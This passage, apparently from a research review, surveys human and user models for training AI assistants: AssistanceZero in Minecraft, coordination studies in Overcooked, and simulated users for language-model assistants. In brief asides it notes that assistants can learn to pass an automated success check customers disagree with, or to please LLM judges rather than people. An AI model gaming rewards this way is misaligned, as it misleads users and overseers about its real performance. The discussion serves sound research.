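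| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The models that maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitation model predicted people's individual actions best, but it built much more slowly than they did, apparently because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model predicted actions almost as well as the imitation model and built at nearly the same speed as people.

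Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, so the model with the most accurate one-step predictions was not the best training partner.

They also found that an imitation model with memory predicted people better than one that used only the current state, although their formal definition assumes the latter. One advantage of memory is that a single model can represent builders of different skill and infer from the history which kind it is imitating. The resulting human model depends on the history but not on the AI's policy.

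### The assistant with real people

For the final comparisons, Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with the piKL model. They compared it with an assistant trained on 10,000 simulated episodes to predict the builder's next action without seeing the plan. Like a program that autocompletes code, this assistant acts only when it is confident about what the human will do. They then fine-tuned a second version to imitate the experienced human assistant, much as companies train chatbots on examples of good replies.

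The piKL human took 245 building actions alone, 240 with the autocomplete assistant, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26 per cent of the house. The fine-tuned assistant had only about nine episodes of human assistance to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as it needed. The comparison therefore shows the value of a human model when demonstrations are scarce, but not how well an imitator would do with plenty of them.

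In the study with people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice attempt, they built it once alone and once each with the fine-tuned assistant, AssistanceZero and the human expert, in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

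Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody programmed this response, but if the modeled human breaks only blocks that don't belong, a broken block is evidence about the rest of the wall.

The experiment shows that a best response to a fixed human model can help people who never took part in its training. It does not test whether they would change how they build after weeks with the assistant. AssistanceZero is also not guaranteed to come close to the optimal policy.

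### When both sides learn over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives algorithms with such guarantees for a simpler game in which the human and the assistant both learn. The game has T separate rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and then both see the reward. Nothing carries over between rounds except what they have learned. Her preference can change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so it cannot depend on what the assistant does.

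The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with knowledge of all T preferences. If each player has three actions and there are six preferences, the human has 3⁶ possible policies and the assistant has 3³, which makes 19,683 pairs. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the search manageable by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item has the form "if you do this, I will do that", with one item per human action, and the human picks the item that best suits her current preference. A new item adds less value when the menu already offers good options. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of their maximum.

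The learning algorithms therefore guarantee that the average reward per round eventually reaches at least about 63 per cent of the best pair's reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. So finding the best pair is too hard to do efficiently in the worst case, even in a game without lasting consequences where both sides want the same thing.

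The human, who knows the past preferences, computes a good pair of policies, follows her half, and switches to a new pair only about √T times. The assistant keeps a separate record for each human action and learns which response to it earns the most, using a method that recovers quickly when the best response changes. It doesn't need to know the preferences or even the rules of the game.

If she changes pairs p times, the assistant's loss from catching up grows roughly as √(Tp). With p about √T, this is T^{3/4}, so the average loss per round halves each time T increases sixteenfold. If the two agree on a code in advance, she can use a sequence of actions to tell the assistant its new policy, and the loss grows only as √T. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

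These guarantees are for the long run. If the human and the assistant each have three actions and the constant hidden in the T^{3/4} bound is 1, the bound is uninformative for more than a billion rounds, though actual learning could be much faster. The algorithms also prescribe what the human does, and few people would compute a pair of policies and follow their half while the assistant catches up. The assistant's half is easier to deploy, because its own guarantee requires only that the human rarely change her behaviour. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend the results to long tasks with one lasting goal, such as building a house.

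## Experiments on training partners for people in Overcooked

In Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen, both players know the goal from the start, whereas an assistant in Minecraft has to find out what a person wants to build. The AI in Overcooked only has to work out how its partner will pursue the goal. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the game for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, more than 700 papers have since used Overcooked to study how AIs coordinate with partners they have never met.

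Two cooks move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or use whatever is in front of them. Carroll and colleagues scored games over 400 steps in five kitchens:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide.
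- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts one cook in a better position to fill the pots and the other in a better position to deliver soup.
- *Coordination Ring* is a loop that both cooks have to travel around.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks, so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* is a loop around a long counter, where passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it.

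The game is useful for comparing the two formulations because a designer can change the AI's training partner and leave everything else the same. In self-play, the AI trains with copies of itself. This amounts to searching for both cooks' policies, as in the multi-agent formulation. One policy is then deployed with a person, who may not follow the other policy. If the AI instead trains with a fixed model of a person, the partner is part of the environment and the search covers only the AI's policy.

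### Self-play against a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing with other people and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. They split the recordings in two and trained a human model on each half by behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict a person's next action from the current state. They used one model as the AI's training partner and kept the other out of training, to stand in for a real person in tests.

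The researchers used PPO to train one AI in self-play and another with a cloned human model as part of the environment. They also tried population training, in which three agents learn together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. In most kitchens, an AI trained with a competent human model from the beginning learned to leave the work to the model. They therefore started with self-play and gradually switched to the human model in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

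The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the test model, they struggled to match an AI that imitated people. The AI trained with the human model did much better, though not as well as one trained with the test model itself.

Carroll and colleagues also tried planning in two of the kitchens. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. Paired with itself, it scored even higher than the self-play agents did, but it scored far lower with the test model, largely because it expected its partner to waste no steps. Another planner took the partner's policy as given. It did well when given the test model's exact policy, but when it used the model cloned from the other half of the recordings, the pair often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing.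 Both human models had been made deterministic to keep planning manageable, so nothing broke the loops. The single-agent problem was the right one to solve in both cases, but in the second the planner's model of the dynamics was slightly wrong.

For the final test, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of the three learned AIs. The AI trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01) was significant. These figures leave out 41 games, including many in which the person mostly watched the AI or got in its way. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

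The advantage was also smaller with people than with the test model. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the self-play agents, which the test model could not do. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent carrying soup kept trying to take one route even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to stand somewhere else. The AI trained with the clone could not learn to benefit from this flexibility because the clone did not adapt.

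### Why self-play settles on a convention

The self-play agents had found excellent solutions to the game, but it has several, and each works only if both cooks use it. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. A self-play agent had usually learned only one direction for each part of the task, and when a person went the other way, it kept colliding with them until they gave way. If half of people go anticlockwise, an AI that only goes clockwise will block them. Its self-play score will still be perfect, so more self-play cannot reveal the problem.

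The same thing happened in Asymmetric Advantages, where the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot, the AI stood waiting for a soup from the top one.

Self-play works well in chess and Go because an unexpected move by an opponent is usually a mistake that helps the AI. Carroll and colleagues describe a competitive game in which the AI plans to earn 3 but gets 7 when its opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the AI plans to earn 8, but they both get 1 when its partner errs.

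*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) confirmed that people who play Overcooked follow several conventions. Its method, CoMeDi, trains a set of agents to score well with themselves but badly with one another, so that they find different ways to play, and then trains an AI that can handle all of them. In the user study, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and the CoMeDi AI was the only one with which they scored significantly higher than that (p = 0.045). The convention that ordinary self-play finds worked well in only half of the situations specific to one convention.

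### Where a cloned partner breaks down

Recordings show which conventions people use, but a clone trained on them is reliable only in situations like those recorded. If 1 per cent of a clone's moves are ones that no person would make, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of completing a 400-step game without such a move. Each of these moves can lead to a situation that isn't in the recordings, where the clone predicts the next move less accurately. Some of Carroll and colleagues' clones walked into each other indefinitely, until the researchers programmed them to move at random after three steps in the same place. The clones were especially poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and the researchers blame them for the AI's weaker results there.

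Training can make these errors more harmful, because the learning algorithm searches for whatever behaviour scores highest with the human model, including behaviour that works only because the model is wrong. The recordings also show people playing with people, so they contain no evidence of how anyone responds to an AI. Carroll and colleagues propose recording people with the current AI from time to time and updating the human model. This would correct errors in the situations the current AI creates, but it is the same retraining loop that kept the AI on plates with the informed cook.

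Clones act more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one exposes the AI to more situations. The clone may have helped for this reason rather than because it resembles people. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because population training also adds variety and did not help. But they allowed that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the performance that self-play had lost.

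### A varied set of partners as one environment

Many later researchers replaced the single clone with a large pool of partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, show that this is still a single-agent problem. They write z for whatever distinguishes one partner from another, such as style, skill or reaction speed. If the training program draws z at the start of an episode and the partner then follows π_H(a_H | s, z), averaging over the partner's actions gives an ordinary MDP for each z, just as it does for a single fixed human. The AI seeks the policy with the highest average reward over all values of z, without being told which one it faces. Like θ in an assistance POMDP, z is a hidden part of the state that stays the same throughout the episode, but it describes how the partner plays rather than what they want.

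In the kitchen with two jobs, suppose half of the AI's partners always do onions and the other half always do plates. The AI should start on onions, which earns 2 if the partner does plates and nothing if the partner also does onions. After that round, it knows which type of partner it has. Over 20 rounds, it earns 40 with a partner who does plates and 19 with one who does onions, for an average of 29.5. An AI that knew the partner's type in advance would average 30.

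If the designer averages over the pool separately at every step, the resulting MDP describes a partner who tosses a coin each round. The best policy for that MDP is to do onions every time, but it averages only 20 with the real pool because it keeps colliding with the partners who do onions. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* defines the AI's environment as this kind of average, but also notes that the partner's policy stays fixed for the episode, and gives its AI a memory to recognise the partner. Without a memory, or some trace of the partner's past behaviour in the visible state, an AI that trains with a varied pool can learn only a compromise policy.

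### Pools that replace or extend human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built a pool of training partners without any recordings of people. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points so that the agents would arrive at different conventions. To represent different levels of skill, they saved a copy of each agent at the start of training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. They froze these copies and trained the AI as a best response to the pool, a method they call fictitious co-play.

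The saved early versions turned out to be essential. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in a 540-step game.

| Test partner | Pool includes early versions | Pool of fully trained agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Strouse and colleagues then asked 114 people to play with AIs trained by each method and say which they preferred. Fictitious co-play scored significantly higher than self-play, population training and training with a human clone, and people preferred it to all three. Training with the first large pool of partners therefore worked better than training with human data, but the comparison was somewhat uneven because Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the clone that trained the AI. Carroll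 and colleagues had about three times as much data.

In tests with people, Liang and colleagues instead found that training on human data did better than training with simulated pools, especially in a new, more complicated kitchen where the cooks can use onions or tomatoes. More ingredients allow more ways to play, and a limited pool of agents is likely to miss some of the ones people choose.

The paper's method, GAMMA, can learn from recorded games played by people or by simulated agents. One neural network compresses each game into a short list of numbers, z, and another predicts the partner's actions from z and the game so far. Drawing a new z then produces a new partner, often with a style between those in the recordings. If only a few recordings of people are available, the designer can draw z more often from the region where those people's games fall. GAMMA improved scores with real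 people using either source of data. A designer can therefore use human data to build a varied pool of partners, which makes the choice between one clone and many simulated partners less stark than the earlier comparison suggested.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added an adversary that picks the most instructive partners. An adversary that simply looked for low team scores would choose useless partners, such as one that stands in a corner. Theirs looks for a large value of

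(partner's score with a copy of itself) − (partner's score with the AI).

A partner that stands still scores nothing with either a copy of itself or the AI, so the difference is zero. A partner that scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the AI has a difference of 60, which suggests that the AI has something to learn. The adversary can only choose z and cannot change the network that turns z into behaviour. If it could, the partner might learn to cooperate only with players who give a secret signal and to sabotage everyone else. During training, the adversary reacts to the AI's policy only by choosing which partners the AI trains with. Each partner follows a fixed rule within an episode, and the designer never assumes that a real person would behave like the adversary.

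In a study with 40 people, this method scored significantly higher than an AI trained with a human clone in both kitchens tested. In the kitchen with two ingredients, it also scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best method, GAMMA trained on simulated agents. In Counter Circuit, it did no better than GAMMA or an older population method, perhaps because all three were close to the maximum score. Some of the reported p-values are implausibly small for 40 people who each played one game with each AI (one is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰), perhaps because the analysis treated observations from the same game as independent. The 38 per cent difference is therefore more informative than the p-values.

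*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* reports a smaller study, with 24 people and two AIs that had trained with the same pool of partners. Both AIs choose among several learned skills, but one was also rewarded during training for making its skills differ from one another. That AI scored higher with people in every kitchen, for example 198 against 136 in Asymmetric Advantages and 63 against 40 in Counter Circuit. Performance with people can therefore depend on how an AI learns from a pool as well as on which partners the pool contains. The study's tests with people did not include an AI trained on human data.

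### New kitchens as well as new partners

All the AIs described so far trained in the kitchen where they were later tested. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens. It would then need more general ways to coordinate, since a habit like going clockwise doesn't help in a kitchen without a loop. Zhang and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. An agent that trained only with itself, but in many computer-generated kitchens, coordinated better with new partners.

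However, varying the kitchens does not remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues tested such agents in a simple game where two players score by meeting at either of two goals. The agents did well when the goals moved to new places, but their scores fell when they were paired with separately trained partners, presumably because different agents chose goals in different ways.

Jha and colleagues had tried and failed to combine varied kitchens with varied partners. Zhang and colleagues succeeded by also training the AI to predict the next state of the game. Predicting this well requires predicting the partner's next move, so the AI learns a sort of human model during training. They trained six self-play agents in many kitchens, saved versions from early, middle and late in training, and trained the AI with this pool. In the meeting game, with a new partner and new goals, the AI scored about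 twice as much as the agent trained only with itself. In Overcooked, its internal state showed whether its partner was a beginner or an expert. With an expert, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add the last one, but with a beginner it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion and started the soup itself.

In the human study, 73 people each played one 200-step game with each of six AIs, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new AI scored significantly higher than all the others, including fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and the self-play agent trained in many kitchens. It had never trained in either kitchen, while most of the others had trained in both. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The study did not include an AI trained on human data. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the partners in the new AI's pool were on average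 no more varied than those in the competing pools, so the number of different agents probably does not explain its higher scores.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) also varies both the kitchen and the partner, using 6,000 generated kitchens and earlier versions of the AI as partners. Its training program favours the kitchen and partner pairs with the lowest scores. In tests with a simulated human in five new kitchens, this worked better than favouring the pairs where the AI fell furthest short of an estimated best score. Chaudhary and colleagues found the reverse when they compared similar rules. One likely reason is that You and colleagues' program chooses among kitchens it has confirmed can be completed and partners that have learned to play, while Chaudhary and colleagues' adversary can search for a partner who does nothing.

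### Working together or side by side

These studies judge an AI mainly by the team's score, but in most kitchens two cooks can earn a good score by making separate soups. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured how often the cooks relied on each other. They count an interdependence when one cook's action enables a later action by the other, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The interdependence is constructive if the object ends up in a delivered soup and was not just passed back and forth.

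In the main study, 31 people played with AIs trained by fictitious co-play and three other methods that use pools of partners. These were maximum entropy population (MEP), which rewards variety in the pool, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which gives the partners hidden preferences, and COLE. The table compares two layouts, Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and Forced Coordination, where it is necessary. Here, a hand-off is a constructive interdependence, and an offer is an action by the person that could have led to an interdependence.

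| AI | Counter Circuit: score | Hand-offs | Offers the AI ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Hand-offs | Offers the AI ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Teams with more hand-offs scored higher in Forced Coordination (correlation 0.81), but the correlation was only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, so a high score there is weak evidence that the cooks worked together. When paired with copies of themselves, the COLE and HSP agents both scored 120 in Counter Circuit, but COLE made about 10 hand-offs and HSP fewer than 2.

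The percentage of ignored offers probably overstates how often people tried to cooperate, since someone may put an onion on the counter just to free their hands. The measure also doesn't count keeping out of a partner's way, which is a large part of cooperation in a narrow kitchen. A test with a scripted partner avoids the problem of guessing intentions, because the partner was programmed to keep putting onions on the counter for the AI to cook. HSP and fictitious co-play never took one and scored zero, and COLE ignored 89 per cent of them.

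Biswas and colleagues attribute this to what the AIs experience in training. Suppose trying to pass onions earns the team 3 if the partner joins in and 0 if not, while working alone earns 2 whatever the partner does. Passing is worth trying only if the partner will join in more than two-thirds of the time. Early in training, partners act almost at random and rarely join in, so the agents learn to work alone. The final AI, trained with a pool of such agents, learns to do the same. It may then be close to a best response to the pool and still be a poor partner for someone who wants to pass onions. In preliminary simulations, adding a small reward for constructive hand-offs during training made these hand-offs more common without lowering the team's score.

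### Short games and a known goal

People in these experiments have little time to adapt. Zhang and colleagues' participants each played only one 200-step game with each AI. Such a game lasts about half a minute at the speed of one demonstration for *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, in which 482 steps took about 80 seconds. Participants in the study with 24 people had longer, but still only one session of about 20 minutes with each AI.

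Short tests can rank AIs in the wrong order, as a one-week trial would with the cook who revises her strategy only at weekends. A rigid self-play agent might look better after a week, once people had learned its habits. These experiments show which AIs work well with strangers, but very little about policy-dependent humans, because hardly anyone has time to learn an AI's policy.

The players also share a goal that the designer knows, because every soup earns a fixed reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows what can happen when a person wants something else. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every agent trained in self-play makes onion soup. An AI trained by fictitious co-play with these agents has never trained with a partner who dislikes onions, and it spoils such a person's tomato soup. The paper's remedy is to add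 partners with other preferences to the training pool. The AI can then learn to recognise someone who wants tomato soup, but if its reward is still the soup score, it will help her make it only when that raises the score. For the AI to be rewarded for giving her the soup she wants, its reward would have to depend on her preferences, as in an assistance game.

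## Simulated users in the training of language-model assistants

A person who asks a chatbot to edit a letter usually wants more than her first message mentions. Unlike the AI in Overcooked, the chatbot has to find out what she wants during the conversation. Learning to do this takes a lot of practice, and conversations with people are slow and expensive. Developers therefore let the chatbot practise with a user simulator, a program that writes the user's messages, usually a second language model instructed to play a user.

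Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in this way. Each practice conversation has four steps:

- The training program picks a goal, such as rewriting a text concisely, from a record of real conversations with chatbots. The simulator sees the goal, but the assistant does not.
- The simulator and the assistant take turns for up to five rounds, or until the simulator ends the conversation.
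- Two other language models, which also see the goal, grade the conversation from 0 to 10. The average is the assistant's reward.
- A learning algorithm makes the assistant's replies more likely if they led to a high reward. The simulator stays the same.

This setup is an assistance POMDP in which the goal is θ, the assistant's replies are the actions and the user's messages are the observations. Only the simulator determines what follows a reply, so Suh and colleagues call the user the environment's transition function. Each of the simulator's messages depends on the whole conversation, so the simulator represents a history-dependent human.

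Recorded conversations alone don't provide an environment that responds to the assistant, because the user's next message stays the same whatever the assistant writes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that makes a small mistake in its first reply. A real student would object or get confused, but the recorded student was replying to a correct explanation and carries on. The tutor therefore never practises recovering from its mistakes.

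### A user inside the POMDP

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, write the user into the definition of the problem. Their assistant can use software tools as well as talk, and the state of its POMDP has three parts:

S = S_tool × S_user × S_query

S_tool is the state of the tools, S_user is the state of the simulated user, and S_query is the request that starts the task. At each step, the assistant either calls a tool or sends the user a message. Formally, the user is another component for the assistant to operate. Tool calls have deterministic results, but the user's new state and reply after a message are partly random.

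A simulated user may reveal information too early or change her mind for no reason, and a tool may fail without warning. EAU (environment, agent and user) adds a "meta-agent", a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, to repair these faults during training. It reads the training logs at regular intervals and can edit the simulator, the rewards and the learning algorithm's settings. To make the simulated user easier to edit, Cai and colleagues wrote part of the simulator as explicit rules for what she reveals and when. The simulator follows these rules with probability ε and uses a language model otherwise. The meta-agent can change both the rules and ε.

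With these edits, the assistant no longer faces one POMDP, because each change to the simulator changes the transition probabilities. Cai and colleagues call the process co-evolution but note that it is asymmetric. The assistant learns from rewards, while the user changes only when the meta-agent edits her. A real user might change because she has learned what the assistant tends to do, whereas the simulated user changes because the meta-agent predicts that an edit will improve training, a prediction based on logs that include no human users. EAU is therefore closer to the adversary that chose training partners in Overcooked than to a game between two learners.

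The method raised the overall score by about 15 per cent over the best earlier method, and the number of completed tasks on one benchmark by up to 36.7 per cent. These benchmarks also use simulated users, so the gains show that the edits made training more effective, but not that the edited users were more realistic.

### Two players and one learner

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the multi-agent formulation for a set of technical-support tasks. In one example, a customer's phone has no mobile data. The AI agent can look up her account and enable roaming, but only she can check the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode. The paper models this as a Dec-POMDP in which the agent and the user take turns acting, each with their own tools, and the reward depends on whether the phone works at the end.

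τ²-bench builds its telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, the actions that fix it, and a check that it is gone. Combining the faults produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. GPT-4.1 solved 34 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent of retail tasks and 56 per cent of airline tasks, in which the user could only talk.

Barres and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent had all the tools, including the user's, to find out how much of the difficulty came from working through another person. Success rates were lower in the version with a user, by 18 percentage points for gpt-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. The agent that worked alone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as success, so the drop includes the effect of having to find out what was wrong. When a task needed more than seven actions, agents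 that had to guide a user almost never succeeded. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be better at guiding a user.

The user in τ²-bench is gpt-4.1 with instructions, and it does not learn. Barres and colleagues also let it use its tools only when the agent asks, so that it would still need the agent's help. Once this policy is fixed, the agent faces a POMDP, just as the Minecraft assistant did with its fixed human model. The Dec-POMDP describes who can act on the phone, but only the agent's policy can improve. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that predict how text environments respond, accordingly lists τ²-bench as a model of a "social" world and treats a user's reply as the same kind of output as a web page.

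Restricting the user made the simulator more reliable. Annotators checked whether it had followed its instructions, used its tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. They found errors in 16 per cent of the phone conversations, compared with 40 per cent for retail and 47 per cent for airlines. A simulator could pass all these checks and still behave differently from real customers, who might restart the phone before asking for help or change the wrong setting while the agent is still explaining.

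### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, directly measured the difference between human and simulated users. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The AI agent was GPT-5.2 in every case.

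The simulators differed from people in how they wrote, how much information they gave at once, how they handled uncertainty and how they reacted when things went wrong. The table gives one or two examples of each difference.

| Behaviour | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
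| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

When an agent asked for a customer's name and postcode, the person playing the customer gave only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number. GPT-4o needed three messages to return the product, and the person needed eight. People were also more likely to accuse the agent of doing a bad job, while simulators tended to politely suggest something else. Zhou and colleagues counted such phrases across all messages, so the counts do not measure how either group responds to a particular mistake.

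To compare simulators, they built an index from 0 to 100. If a behaviour has the value M for the simulator and H for people, the score for that behaviour is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o therefore scores about 7 for short messages and 48 for politeness. The index averages six numbers. Four are the average scores for the four kinds of behaviour, and the other two measure how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people and how closely the simulator's opinion of the agent matches people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Since most of the behaviour scores compare averages, a simulator could do well on them even if its customers were all very similar.

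The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier. The four simulators specially trained to behave like users or people made them harder. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complex instructions, so a simulator can make a task harder without being more realistic.

Better instructions may not fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13 per cent of messages, compared with 6 per cent for people and 7 per cent for the original simulator. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test of one prompt, so a better one might still work.

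The reward can be unrealistic too. In τ-bench, a program marks each attempt as a success or failure based on the final state of a database. People considered the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. An assistant trained on this reward would learn to pass the program's check even where customers disagreed with the result.

The participants were playing a role rather than solving their own problems, and all of them lived in the United States. Customers with real money at stake might differ from the simulators in other ways.

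### Which simulator produces the better assistant

A simulator that writes unlike a person might still be good practice. Suh and colleagues tested this by training assistants that differed only in the simulator they practised with. Every assistant started from the same small language model, and the main simulators all used the same larger one:

- The *role-playing simulator* had instructions to act as a user.
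- The *version with real openings* took its first message from a real conversation and made up the rest.
- The *version with personas* also received a random description of its character, such as being impatient.
- The *fine-tuned simulator* learned to predict users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations with chatbots, much as the cloned partners in Overcooked learned to predict people's moves.

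Suh and colleagues first had the assistants continue 1,024 real conversations held out of training, and other language models judged the replies. The assistants beat the original, untrained one in 55.4, 59.9, 61.3 and 68.4 per cent of cases, in the order of the list. The advantage of the fine-tuned simulator over plain role-play was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

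Role-play was not significantly more useful with a more capable model, perhaps because its writing is more fluent but no more like a user's. A larger fine-tuned simulator did help, and the assistant trained with it beat the original in 75.0 per cent of cases.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic and worked with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

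| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play vs original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

Training the assistant with the role-playing simulator had no detectable benefit for people, while training it with the fine-tuned simulator had a modest one. The study covers only English writing with a small assistant, but it is one of the few to test with real people what an assistant learned from simulated users. Its results agree with Carroll and colleagues' finding in Overcooked that training with a partner trained to imitate people worked better than self-play.

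### Success with other simulators

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new assistant is expensive, so researchers often test an assistant with simulators it was not trained with, as Suh and colleagues did. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
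| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on a separate set of conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would think the two trained assistants were equally good. Tests with the other simulators reveal the difference between them, and Suh and colleagues suggest that such tests can substitute for human trials.

The tests identified the better assistant, but they misleadingly indicated that the other had also improved. The assistant trained with role-play gained 12 points with each of the two fine-tuned simulators, neither of which was used in its training, but people liked it no better than the original. One possible reason is that the judges were the same language models that had provided the reward in training, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that they score highly. The simulated conversations also covered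 many more kinds of task than the human study.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) put more work into the simulator in *MIMESIS*. They trained a language model to predict users' messages, then trained it further on conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator learned to write a private thought before each message. They also identified 13 difficult user habits in these conversations, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually asking for more and refusing to clarify. In simulated customer-support conversations, they rewarded the simulator for showing a given habit naturally and at a suitable moment.

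The simulator was then frozen and used to train an agent. Tested in eight environments with nine other simulators, the agent did better with every simulator than an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The average score rose from 26.10 to 29.54.

A form of coaching raised it further, to 31.09. After each conversation, another model reads the agent's replies together with the simulator's private thoughts and next messages, and writes notes on what the agent could have done better. Training then gives more weight to the parts of each reply to which a copy of the agent assigns a higher probability after reading the notes. The notes give the agent much more detailed feedback than a single score. But they also tie it more closely to one language model's account of what users think, because that model produced the private thoughts.

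All nine test users were programs. The consistent improvement is good evidence that the agent had not just learned the quirks of MIMESIS, but given the role-play result, it is weaker evidence that people would notice a difference.

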